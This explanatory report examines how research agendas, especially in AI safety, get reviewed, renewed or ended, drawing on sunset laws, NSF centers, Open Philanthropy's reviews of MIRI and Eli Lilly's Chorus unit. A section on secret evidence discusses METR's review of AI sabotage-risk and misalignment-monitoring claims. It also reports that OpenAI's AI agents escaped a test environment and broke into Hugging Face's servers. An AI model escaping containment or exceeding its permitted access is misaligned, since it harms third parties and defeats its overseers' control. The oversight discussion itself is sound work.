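*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects results from 505 recent reviews in 11 states. About 21% led to termination. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounted for most of these, and without it the share was about 11%. A single review can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work.

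Even abolishing an agency may not end its work. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, and gave the job of regulating them to a committee under the nursing board. In 2025, the Texas legislature let the state's lottery commission expire but moved the lottery to another agency, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*.

Renewal probably became the usual result for several reasons. Legislators closed many of the easiest targets, mostly minor agencies, in the early years. The remaining agencies often did something the public needed, so the threat to close them wasn't very believable. Reviewers could also recommend changes instead of closure, which let everyone claim that the process had worked. In a small sample that Baugus and Bose examined, 12 of 15 reviews ended in renewal, seven with significant changes or recommendations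 and five with no significant changes.

Reviews can be worthwhile even when most end in renewal. The Texas Sunset Commission estimates that since 1985 its work has produced $17 in savings and new revenue for every dollar spent on it, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Baugus and Bose also cite a study by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Several states have repealed their sunset laws.

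### What makes a renewal review real

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that these laws work best when expiration is a credible threat and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". NSF's experience suggests it also matters what reviewers compare the old work with.

| Review | Cases | Share that ended or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset reviews in 11 states | 505 | 21% |
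| The same, without Ohio | 231 | 11% |
| Texas sunset reviews since 1977 | 603 | 7%, or 16% including mergers and transfers |
| NSF's third-year reviews of its first 21 centers | 21 | 14% |
| Completed NSF centers competing with new proposals | 10 | 70% |

NSF rejected few centers when it judged them on their own progress, but rejected most when it judged them against newcomers. The two rejection rates aren't strictly comparable, since the first group of centers was young and the second had already received a decade of funding. NSF's staff and reviewers also preferred emerging fields, and saw little reason to pay a center to "plow the same ground". Still, it is much harder to approve an adequate old project when that means turning down a promising new one.

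A safety group can arrange a similar contest by inviting proposals for an agenda's staff and budget some months before the agenda expires. If the old agenda competes with four new proposals and all five are equally promising, it should win about one time in five. It may deserve to win more often because its tools already work and its staff know the problem. But if old agendas win nine times out of ten, the group should ask whether its reviewers are really comparing the proposals.

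New proposals have an unfair advantage too, because nobody has found their flaws yet. The group can correct for this by comparing what its researchers promised in past proposals with what they delivered. If they typically delivered half, reviewers should expect about half of what they promise in new ones.

NSF also required returning centers to present a fresh vision. This prevents a team from resubmitting its old proposal, but it can push researchers to reinvent work they ought to finish. Eight of the ten centers that seemed most successful after losing NSF's money had planned to continue in much the same form, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. Struggling centers may have changed direction because they were already in trouble, but the pattern is a reason not to demand novelty for its own sake. Applicants for renewal should state what they predicted at the start, what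 happened, and what they would learn from another term.

Unlike a routine ending, losing a contest can also damage a team's reputation. About half of the centers that reapplied unsuccessfully thought the loss had reduced their support from industry. A small safety group could similarly lose support from its few donors, so a funder that runs such contests should say publicly that most good agendas will lose.

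### The costs of a known end date

A fixed end date can cut off good work. Many former NSF centers called the 10- or 11-year limit arbitrary, because some centers had peaked early while others were still at the forefront of their fields. Yet 60% agreed that ten years was long enough to establish a center and change how its university did engineering research. They objected mainly to the sudden loss of money. Reducing funding gradually helps with that, and a renewal contest gives the best work a way to continue, but neither helps an agenda whose value nobody can see yet.

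People may also leave before the end. During the transition, 57% of NSF's centers had difficulty keeping faculty members committed, and many lost interest as the chance of large grants shrank. Rubin and O'Shea expected other institutions to recruit heavily from a successful area as its term ran out. This is good for the scientists but could leave too few people to finish the work. Guaranteeing a few months' pay after the end date, only to those who stay until then, would give people a reason to finish.

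A deadline can also change the research. If a team has two years to justify renewal, it will prefer questions it can answer in two years, much as Manso predicted for workers on short contracts. This helps if the team would otherwise put off testing its central idea, but if that idea needs three years of preparation, the team may spend its time on publishable side projects instead. The length of the term should therefore depend on the agenda.

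### How long an AI safety agenda should get

Janelia's 15-year limit and NSF's ten-year limit are too long for most AI safety agendas, since the models they study can change within months. Even the four years that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team span many rounds of new models. At the other extreme, Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is meant for a single line of inquiry.

The group should first estimate how long a fair trial takes. In the worked calculation, this was about two years for a fast agenda and almost five for a slow one. The group should then estimate how long its assumptions about AI will hold. For work on the internals of current models, a term of 12 to 18 months seems reasonable, because the results should come quickly and the models will soon be out of date. A mathematical theory that doesn't depend on any particular model could have three to five years, with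 a yearly check on whether it can still finish in time. If a fair trial would take longer than the assumptions will last, the group needs an earlier test or a different agenda, because no end date can solve that problem.

AI agents that speed up research should shorten these terms, mainly because they speed up the alternatives too. In the worked calculation, a team with a reliable rival agenda should switch after about eleven months without a breakthrough. If agents doubled the speed of both agendas at the same yearly cost, the team should switch after about five months. A team with no rival agenda would stop only about two months earlier than it would without agents, because faster progress also makes its own work better value. A group that set its end dates before it began using such agents should therefore reconsider those dates.

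### A fixed date or an event

A fixed date is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but it can come long after the agenda has lost its purpose. Suppose a six-person team has a two-year term, and an advance in AI makes its work pointless at a random moment during those two years. On average, the team will continue for another year before the term ends, wasting six person-years. If the advance triggered a review that ended the work within a month, the team would waste at most half a person-year.

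Ending an agenda at each new model generation, unless someone renews it, would catch such changes sooner. But companies decide what to call a new generation, and some releases change very little. If there were four new generations a year and each review took everyone two weeks, the team would spend 15% of its time on reviews. If no new generation came, the agenda would never expire.

A sunset clause works better if it names an event that would undermine the agenda's central assumption, and if that event can bring the end date forward but never push it back. For example, an agenda might aim to catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. It could end on 30 June 2028, or three months after two leading companies release models whose reasoning people can no longer read, whichever comes first. The group could still renew the agenda, for instance if older models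 with readable reasoning remained in wide use. Staff would know about both possible end dates when they joined, and would have at least three months' notice if the releases ended the agenda early.

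## Independent judges and external review

The people who run a research agenda know it best, but their wish to renew it at its end date is weak evidence that it is working. They chose it because they found it convincing, and they may lose their jobs if it ends.

Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders recommend continuing 95% of good agendas and 85% of bad ones. Outsiders know less, and recommend continuing 70% of good agendas and 35% of bad ones. The table shows the chance that an agenda is good after each recommendation, if the odds were even beforehand.

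| Who judges | If they recommend continuing | If they recommend stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 53% | 25% |
| Outsiders | 67% | 32% |

Insiders' support for a research agenda is weak evidence that it is worth continuing, even though they understand the work better than outsiders do. But when insiders recommend stopping, that is stronger evidence than the same recommendation from outsiders. A group may therefore not need outside review when its own researchers want to drop an agenda, and needs it most when they all want to continue.

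### Five kinds of judge

External review, strictly defined, is assessment by people who neither work on an agenda nor depend on its survival. A new manager or an internal opponent may not fully meet that standard, but both can learn things that outsiders can't.

| Judge | What the judge knows | Whom the judge depends on | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New manager | Potentially everything, though much of it comes from the team | The organization's leaders | Stop the work and move the staff |
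| Internal opponent, a colleague who argues against renewal | The technical details and the failures nobody wrote up | The same employer, and perhaps the same boss | Argue |
| Standing board | Mostly what the director reports, a few times a year | Often the founder who recruited its members | Refuse a budget or replace the director |
| Funder's panel | Papers, proposals and interviews | The funder | Recommend more or less money |
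| Paid outside evaluators | Whatever the organization agrees to show them | Whoever pays them and gives them access | Advise, and publish if their contract allows it |

None of these judges has full knowledge, independence and power at once. A new manager comes close to having all three, but, as in the experiments on inherited decisions, replacing the manager helps less if the new one liked the plan from the start.

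An internal opponent is easy to arrange, and groups often do it by asking someone to play devil's advocate. In the 2001 paper *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported an experiment in which groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A safety group should therefore look for a colleague who already doubts the agenda.

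The judges can also work together. A staff member who doubts the agenda could check that an outside reviewer has heard about the failed experiments, and the reviewer could then write the assessment and send it directly to a board member. A group of three people may have no doubter and a board made up of friends. It could exchange reviews with another small group, which would take each group perhaps a week, but both would have to accept that colleagues working on neighboring agendas often compete with them for grants.

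### Intel and the imaginary successor

Andy Grove, the president of Intel, once tried to get an outsider's view without bringing in an outsider. Intel started out making memory chips, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies were beating it in that market and it was losing money. In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Grove recalls asking Gordon Moore, the chief executive, in mid-1985 what a new chief executive would do if the board threw the two of them out. Moore replied immediately that the newcomer would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove then asked why they shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves.

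The imaginary successor had no past decisions to defend, but Grove and Moore still knew the company and had the power to act. Even so, Grove struggled to tell colleagues plainly about the decision. For a while he let development continue on a memory product that he and the manager in charge both knew Intel had no plans to sell. When Intel finally told its customers, one remarked that it had taken a long time.

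Robert Burgelman, a management researcher at Stanford, gives the conversation between Grove and Moore less weight. In *Fading Memories* (1994), he describes how Intel allocated factory capacity by a rule that favored the products with the best margins. By the time the two men talked, middle managers following this rule had been moving production from memory chips to microprocessors for years, and Intel's share of the main memory market had shrunk to a few percent. Grove and Moore may mostly have recognized a change that was well under way.

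Grove published his account 11 years later, after microprocessors had made Intel enormously successful. It is good evidence that he found the question useful, but not that Intel would have stayed in memory chips without it. Executives who asked the same question and then dropped a business that would have recovered probably didn't write books about it. Still, the question takes only a few minutes. It probably works best where the losses are as plain as Intel's were, and the leaders of a safety group may have no idea what their successors would do.

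### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy made an unusually thorough attempt to judge MIRI's agent foundations agenda, because its staff and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and preferred work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might contribute. The request also excluded older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's advisers, might have collaborated on.

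Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For instance, someone who can't calculate a very distant digit of π should presumably give it a one-in-ten chance of being 7. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

Two of the foundation's four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each of the four papers. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. These reviewers judged the arguments, their novelty and their difficulty, while the advisers focused on whether the work would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met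 for a day to compare impressions.

Before sending the papers out, the foundation asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict the reviews. Soares later published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table compares them with the verdicts, which come largely from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

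| Work | External reviewers | Published ratings by advisers of its promise for AI safety | Soares's forecast of a "good" external review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | One, who was impressed | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" | 10% |
| *Optimal Predictors*, a draft | Two, in a set of very mixed reviews | None | 25% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two, neither of them impressed | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" | 20% |
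| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Two, neither of them impressed | One or other of the same two ratings | 8% |
| Logical induction, then unpublished | None, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality | None, though Christiano and Dewey reviewed a presentation | None |

The external reviewer of the first paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The two reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* considered it much less difficult, but disagreed about how long the work would take. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the paper's proofs. Soares had said it would be quite surprising if anyone called the result incorrect.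 MIRI conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and published clarifications.

The foundation concluded that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

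The foundation had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. Instead it gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It thought its assessment of the research might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to make one. It also valued MIRI's early role in explaining why AI might not share human values, and hoped that MIRI would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field. Part of the money was a "participation grant" in recognition of the time MIRI's senior staff had put into the review. The foundation acknowledged that one could argue for any amount from nothing to the full $1.5 million.

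### What MIRI said in reply

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was especially compelling alone. The first gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. The second gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit of π has appeared so far. The simple methods for these two tasks conflicted, and attempts to combine them led MIRI to logical induction, which does both. A reviewer who read only one of the papers could hardly have predicted that result.

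Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to judging the work by its difficulty. In an email written before the reviews, he predicted that the ideas people eventually use in safe AI will have very simple cores, and that reviewers who haven't struggled with the problem for years will think they could have come up with those ideas. This may be true of some good ideas, but reviewers would respond the same way to many trivial ones.

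Soares thought the real disagreement was over two of MIRI's views. MIRI expected it to be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and it was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Reviews of individual papers could not settle whether either view was right.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the negative reviews were weak evidence. For example, if a reviewer is unimpressed by 80% of good agendas of this kind and 95% of bad ones, a negative review lowers the probability that an agenda is good from 50% to 46%. A positive review raises it from 50% to 80%, because a good agenda is four times as likely to receive one. Anyone who dismisses negative reviews on these grounds should therefore take a positive one seriously,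 including the one MIRI received the following year.

### Why the funding rose

| Grant | Amount | Term | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Doubt about the negative verdict, and MIRI's wider contributions |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | A very positive review of logical induction, and less concern about signaling an endorsement |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | The pooled judgments of a grants committee |
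| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | The committee's judgments again, with the pros and cons much as before |

The 2017 review came from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The reviewer was more excited about MIRI's technical work than anyone with comparable credentials Open Philanthropy had previously found. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and it decided to pay for about half of MIRI's budget. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

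A committee set the amounts of the later grants by pooling its members' judgments, as described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The 2020 total included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. That total and the money left from the 2019 grant covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). The yearly amount was almost nine times the first grant.

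Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI were for general support, and by then MIRI's largest project was its private search for alternatives to today's machine learning. The grants therefore did not necessarily show that Open Philanthropy had come to believe in agent foundations, though an outsider who saw only the funding could have concluded that.

### What the reviewers got right and wrong

The advisers' most useful judgment was the conditional one about deep learning, because it identified the development that would make the agenda least useful. Eight years later, MIRI's leaders parted with the Agent Foundations team because AI was advancing too quickly for the work to pay off in time. Nobody has shown that the agenda's ideas were wrong, though, and 20 years have not yet passed.

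Some external reviewers made less accurate forecasts. One did not believe that the methods and results in *Asymptotic Convergence* would lead to significant future work. By MIRI's account, they had already helped lead to logical induction, which later won over the machine learning researcher. The reviewers underestimated how much theoretical progress the agenda could produce, but they could still be right about its practical value, since logical induction may never make an AI system safer.

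The reviewers could not have foreseen that MIRI's 2017 research directions would fail, because MIRI had not yet begun that work. The foundation had planned a deeper reassessment for about 2018, and said it would then probably need to see a clearer case for the existing research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. These conditions were sensible for the agendas it knew about. But the foundation renewed its support early, MIRI changed direction, and the published reasons for the 2019 and 2020 grants were brief.

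Secrecy did not have to prevent another technical review. In 2016, MIRI had let Christiano and Dewey assess logical induction while it was still confidential. A funder paying for most of a private program could ask for the same kind of confidential review each time the main agenda changes.

The choice of advisers also shows how hard it is to find independent experts in a small field. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a rival agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work of that kind. They didn't depend on MIRI's survival, but they believed in an alternative. Christiano had thought about MIRI's questions the longest and was the most optimistic about its work. Open Philanthropy suspected that his optimism came from understanding the problem better, but people who have spent years on a question may also like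 it more.

### How well expert panels predict research

Reviewers of ordinary science do have some ability to tell better projects from worse ones. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 research grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each proposal's review score with what the grant later produced, after allowing for the applicant's publication record, past grants, institution and career stage. A score that was worse by one standard deviation (a typical difference between grants) went with:

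- 7% fewer publications
- 15% fewer citations
- 19% fewer publications with a very high impact
- 14% fewer patents that built on the work

The panels therefore knew something they could not have learned from the applicants' records alone. But Li and Agha had outcomes only for proposals that NIH funded, so their study can't show how many rejected proposals would have succeeded. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2016 and found that, among proposals in the best fifth, scores predicted productivity poorly. Panels may be reasonably good at spotting weak proposals but unable to rank the strong ones.

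*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues, found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The team ran a grant competition at a leading medical school and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by how far a proposal combined topics that earlier publications had not combined.

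Some of the low scores given to novel proposals may have been correct. New combinations often fail, and the experiment did not follow the proposals to see which would have worked. Boudreau and colleagues think bias is more likely, because evaluators may struggle to see the value of unfamiliar ideas. The finding about expertise complicates the choice of reviewers, because an expert in the same area knows more of a proposal's faults and may mark it down for problems that a more distant reviewer would miss in every proposal.

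Given these results, false stops are a serious risk in AI safety, where many small agendas are novel by design. A panel that averages its scores tends to favor an agenda that everyone finds acceptable over one that a single reviewer thinks is brilliant and the rest think is odd. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave one enthusiast's opinion a lot of weight, which is a good way to protect unusual work.

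But a group can also keep asking until someone likes its agenda. Suppose, as before, that each reviewer would be impressed by 20% of good agendas of this kind and 5% of bad ones. If 12 reviewers judge the same work independently, at least one will be impressed by 93% of the good agendas and 46% of the bad ones. Finding one enthusiast among 12 therefore only doubles the odds that the agenda is good, whereas enthusiasm from the only reviewer asked would quadruple them. MIRI's enthusiast was judging a stronger result than most of the earlier reviewers had seen, so repeated asking doesn't fully explain the favorable review. In general, a funder should decide in advance how many people it will ask.

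Reviewers can also make their errors easier to find later. Along with a score, each could give a specific forecast, such as whether anyone outside the group will use the method within two years. The group could make forecasts too, as Soares did. If the reviewers who recommended stopping get several of these forecasts wrong, another group may have good reason to resume the agenda.

### When the evidence is secret

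Besides testing AI capabilities, METR reviews AI companies' claims about how dangerous their own systems are. It does not decide which research agendas a company should pursue, but its reviews illustrate a problem that anyone judging a private agenda will face.

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would act against people's interests, along with an internal review and one by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and other materials. METR can therefore see much more than the public, but only with Anthropic's permission.

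Readers can often accept an external review that withholds some information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four companies, stated that nothing withheld from readers was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Withheld material affected METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

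A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, for instance if they would help someone evade its monitoring. Readers must then trust METR's description of evidence they can't check. They still learned that the hidden evidence existed and that it made the company's safeguards look worse. Someone reviewing a secret research agenda could likewise report that hidden evidence exists and that it makes the agenda look worse, without revealing any technical detail.

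Reviewers can also publish how their opinion changed. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on AI systems automating research, it released its original review and an updated one that anticipated the company's revisions, with an appendix on the differences. If a funder's panel did this, readers could tell which criticisms a research group had answered and which the panel had merely dropped.

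### The OpenAI dismissals and protection for dissent

Outside judges depend on what insiders tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with METR. The dispute was about staff conduct, and neither side has described it as a disagreement over research agendas.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

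The researchers rejected that account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak reported being told that the firing was for how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

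Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the researchers sent the letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. The letter said that OpenAI's communication about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The public statements don't settle whether OpenAI found a serious breach that it can't describe without repeating it, or punished people for doing their jobs. Either way, employees who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably tell outside reviewers less.

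OpenAI's staff had an earlier reason to be cautious. In June 2024 MIRI relayed the journalist Kelsey Piper's report that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticize it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's executives then told former employees that the company would not enforce the agreements.

An organization that wants honest outside review should settle the rules before the reviewer arrives. It can list what staff may share, name someone who will rule on unclear cases within a day or two, and let the reviewer interview people without their managers present. If someone shares too much by mistake, a person outside the team under review should decide how to respond. These rules would also protect the organization, since an employee who ignored them could not easily claim to have misunderstood them.

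People who doubt an agenda need protection even if they never speak to an outsider. In a group of three, the doubter may be arguing to end two colleagues' jobs as well as their own. The group could let any member attach a dissent to the renewal proposal, as MIRI did when it printed Lisa's disagreement in its 2024 strategy update. The funder could also speak to each member separately. Guaranteed pay after the end date would also help, because a member with serious doubts would not have to keep quiet to pay the rent.

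## Portfolios, budgets and staff: making a stop affordable

Guaranteed pay makes it easier for one member of a three-person group to argue for stopping, but if the other two agree, the organization still closes. A research director with five agendas can end one without closing the organization. About a fifth of the staff can then join the other four agendas or start something new, and the organization keeps its grants, computers and reputation. It is also easier to judge which of five agendas is weakest than whether a single agenda is good enough.

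### The arithmetic of several bets

Suppose an organization runs five agendas, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one success is 41%. The chance that at least four fail is 92%. The organization should therefore expect to stop most of its work, and if it has kept all five agendas for years, it probably isn't checking them very hard.

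*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) explains that a drug company's portfolio has to be large enough for its successes to make up for its failures. GlaxoSmithKline had 261 drug projects in its pipeline, so it could end one without raising doubts about whether the company should exist.

The figure of 41% is too high if the agendas share an assumption. Suppose all five produce tools for reading the internals of neural networks, and the tools will be useful only if dangerous AI systems are built much like today's language models. Suppose also that this assumption has a 25% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 23%.

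| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Five independent agendas | 41% |
| Five that share the assumption | 23% |
| Ten independent agendas | 65% |
| Ten that share the assumption | 25% |
| Five that share the assumption and one that doesn't need it | 31% |

The five related agendas are worth about as much as two and a half independent ones. Adding five more related agendas raises the chance of a success by less than two percentage points, while adding one unrelated agenda raises it by almost eight.

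A shared assumption also affects what a group should do after a failure. If one of the five related agendas fails and nobody knows why, the chance of success for each of the others drops from 10% to 6.7%. A director who moves the staff to one of those agendas may be choosing work that has just become less promising.

Counting agendas doesn't show which ones depend on the same assumption. Arb Research lists sparse coding and reverse engineering separately, but both need a network's workings to break down into parts that people can understand. Similarly, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work at AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because companies favor research that needs their own models and partly because of culture and groupthink.

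A group can better estimate how many independent agendas it has by listing the two or three assumptions each agenda depends on, then checking which agendas would fail if a given assumption were false. If four of its five agendas would fail together, the group has closer to two independent agendas.

### Three ways to hold several agendas

The first way to run a portfolio of agendas is to put them all in one organization. Irving is leaving AISI to start a nonprofit for alignment research and plans "a portfolio of different bets", because no single bet is very likely to work. There, the research director can end an agenda and give its staff other work the same week. The drawback is that the same director probably chose all the agendas, hired people who like them, and has a favorite.

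The second is for a funder to support many groups that each have one agenda. AISI's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with backing from governments, charities and AI companies, does this. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after review by experts and a moderation board. Total funding has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Even if the first 60 projects received all of it, grants would average only £450,000, and AISI plans further rounds.

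These projects are more varied than one director would probably choose. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including when to make a system forget. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. If one of these projects failed, we would learn little about the other two. But all 60 depend on having enough time to finish the research and use it, so they could all fail together if AI advances too quickly.

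A funder can refuse to renew a grant, but it usually can't give the researchers another job. This matters less for a tenured professor, who can drop a failed project and keep a salary, than for a nonprofit that exists for one idea and may have to close without it. Funding separate groups therefore produces more varied agendas but makes each one harder to stop.

The third way is to define a team by what its members can do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that its skills are useful well beyond the reverse engineering it used to do. Its members know how to work with a model's internals, investigate one strange behavior in depth, and test competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. They now describe ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and say they don't much care whether the team keeps "interpretability" in its name. This probably made it easier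 to cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, because nobody's job depended on that method.

The argument has limits. A team that chooses problems to suit its skills may never consider problems that need different ones. DeepMind's researchers also have a large company paying their salaries, and their skills are in demand. Someone who has spent ten years on a mathematical theory of agents may find it much harder to move to other work.

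| Arrangement | Who can end an agenda | What happens to the staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organization, many agendas | The research director | They move to another agenda | The agendas tend to share assumptions |
| One funder, many single-agenda groups | The group itself, or the funder at renewal | They may lose their jobs | Each group has a strong reason to continue |
| A team defined by skills | The team and its leader | They stay together and change problems | The team may consider only problems that suit it |

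### Grants that let a group stop

A funder can reduce the second arrangement's weakness through its grant terms. Unlike an agenda-specific grant, an unrestricted one lets a group change agendas without asking permission, but some donors have good reason to avoid it. For example, a donor who wants more research on debate may not want to fund a publicity campaign.

One compromise is for the funder to restrict the grant to a problem, such as supervising AI systems that know more than their users, and to name the agenda only as the current plan. The group could then switch agendas after giving the funder a month's notice, unless the funder objected.

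A funder can also pay groups to stop early. Suppose it gives ten groups two-year grants, and after a year four are failing. Without exit grants, one of the four stops and returns its second year of funding, and the other three spend theirs. If the funder offers six months' funding to any group that stops, three stop. The funder pays 18 months of exit grants but saves 24 months of funding, because two more groups stop a year early. If only two groups stopped in total, it would break even. The exit grants are also useful if the groups spend part of the six months writing up what went wrong. HHMI and its Janelia campus already give departing scientists this kind of funding.

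Groups can build some of this protection themselves. A group that saves 10% of its annual costs each year will have a six-month reserve after five years. That is enough to write up a failed agenda and apply for new grants. But a full year's reserve would be safer, because the replacement agenda in the worked calculation needed a year of preparation. Few three-person groups have that much saved, and some may worry that a funder who sees a large reserve will decide they don't need a grant.

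Larger organizations can reserve part of the budget for new agendas. If the total budget is fixed and 20% of it goes to new work each year, 20% of the old work has to end each year, and agendas will last five years on average. Leaders then have to choose what to drop, even if every existing agenda looks respectable. This works only if they protect the reserved share, because money not yet assigned to a team is the easiest to cut in a bad year.

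### Chorus and drugs without owners

In the early 2000s, the drug company Eli Lilly set up Chorus, a unit whose staff could stop a drug without risking their own jobs. Chorus takes an experimental drug as far as proof of concept, which means early evidence in people that the drug probably works and has no obvious serious side effects. It then recommends that Lilly continue or stop.

Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes how the Chorus unit worked. It had 24 employees, each of whom handled several drugs at once. None could follow a drug into later development, so nobody's career depended on a drug's success. Chorus valued an experiment by how much it raised or lowered a drug's estimated chance of reaching the market. About 80% of its spending went to outside experts and contractors, so ending a drug freed most of the money immediately.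 A safety group spends much more of its budget on salaries, so it would find this harder to copy.

Chorus ended work on one drug that Lilly had pursued for too long and revived another that Lilly seems to have dropped too soon. Lilly began working on the first, a treatment for psychosis, in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that very little of the drug was reaching the brain, but the team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and carried on. Lilly gave the drug to Chorus in 2006, and within seven months small trials had shown that it didn't work. The second was a drug for neurological disorders, which Lilly had dropped because similar molecules affected people's vision. Chorus tested it, found no such problem, and produced results good enough for Lilly to resume development.

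Lilly's figures for Chorus as a whole are impressive. Harvard Business Review reported that Chorus worked almost twice as fast as the usual process, at less than a third of the cost. In *Chorus hits high notes for Lilly* (Drug Discovery News, 2010), a Lilly vice president said that Chorus had delivered data on 14 molecules, six of them positive, and saved about $100 million. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) reports substantial improvements in time and cost over the unit's first decade. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* gives success rates in phase II (mid-stage) trials of 54% for Chorus and 29% for Lilly's traditional process, and puts Chorus's productivity at 3 to 10 times higher.

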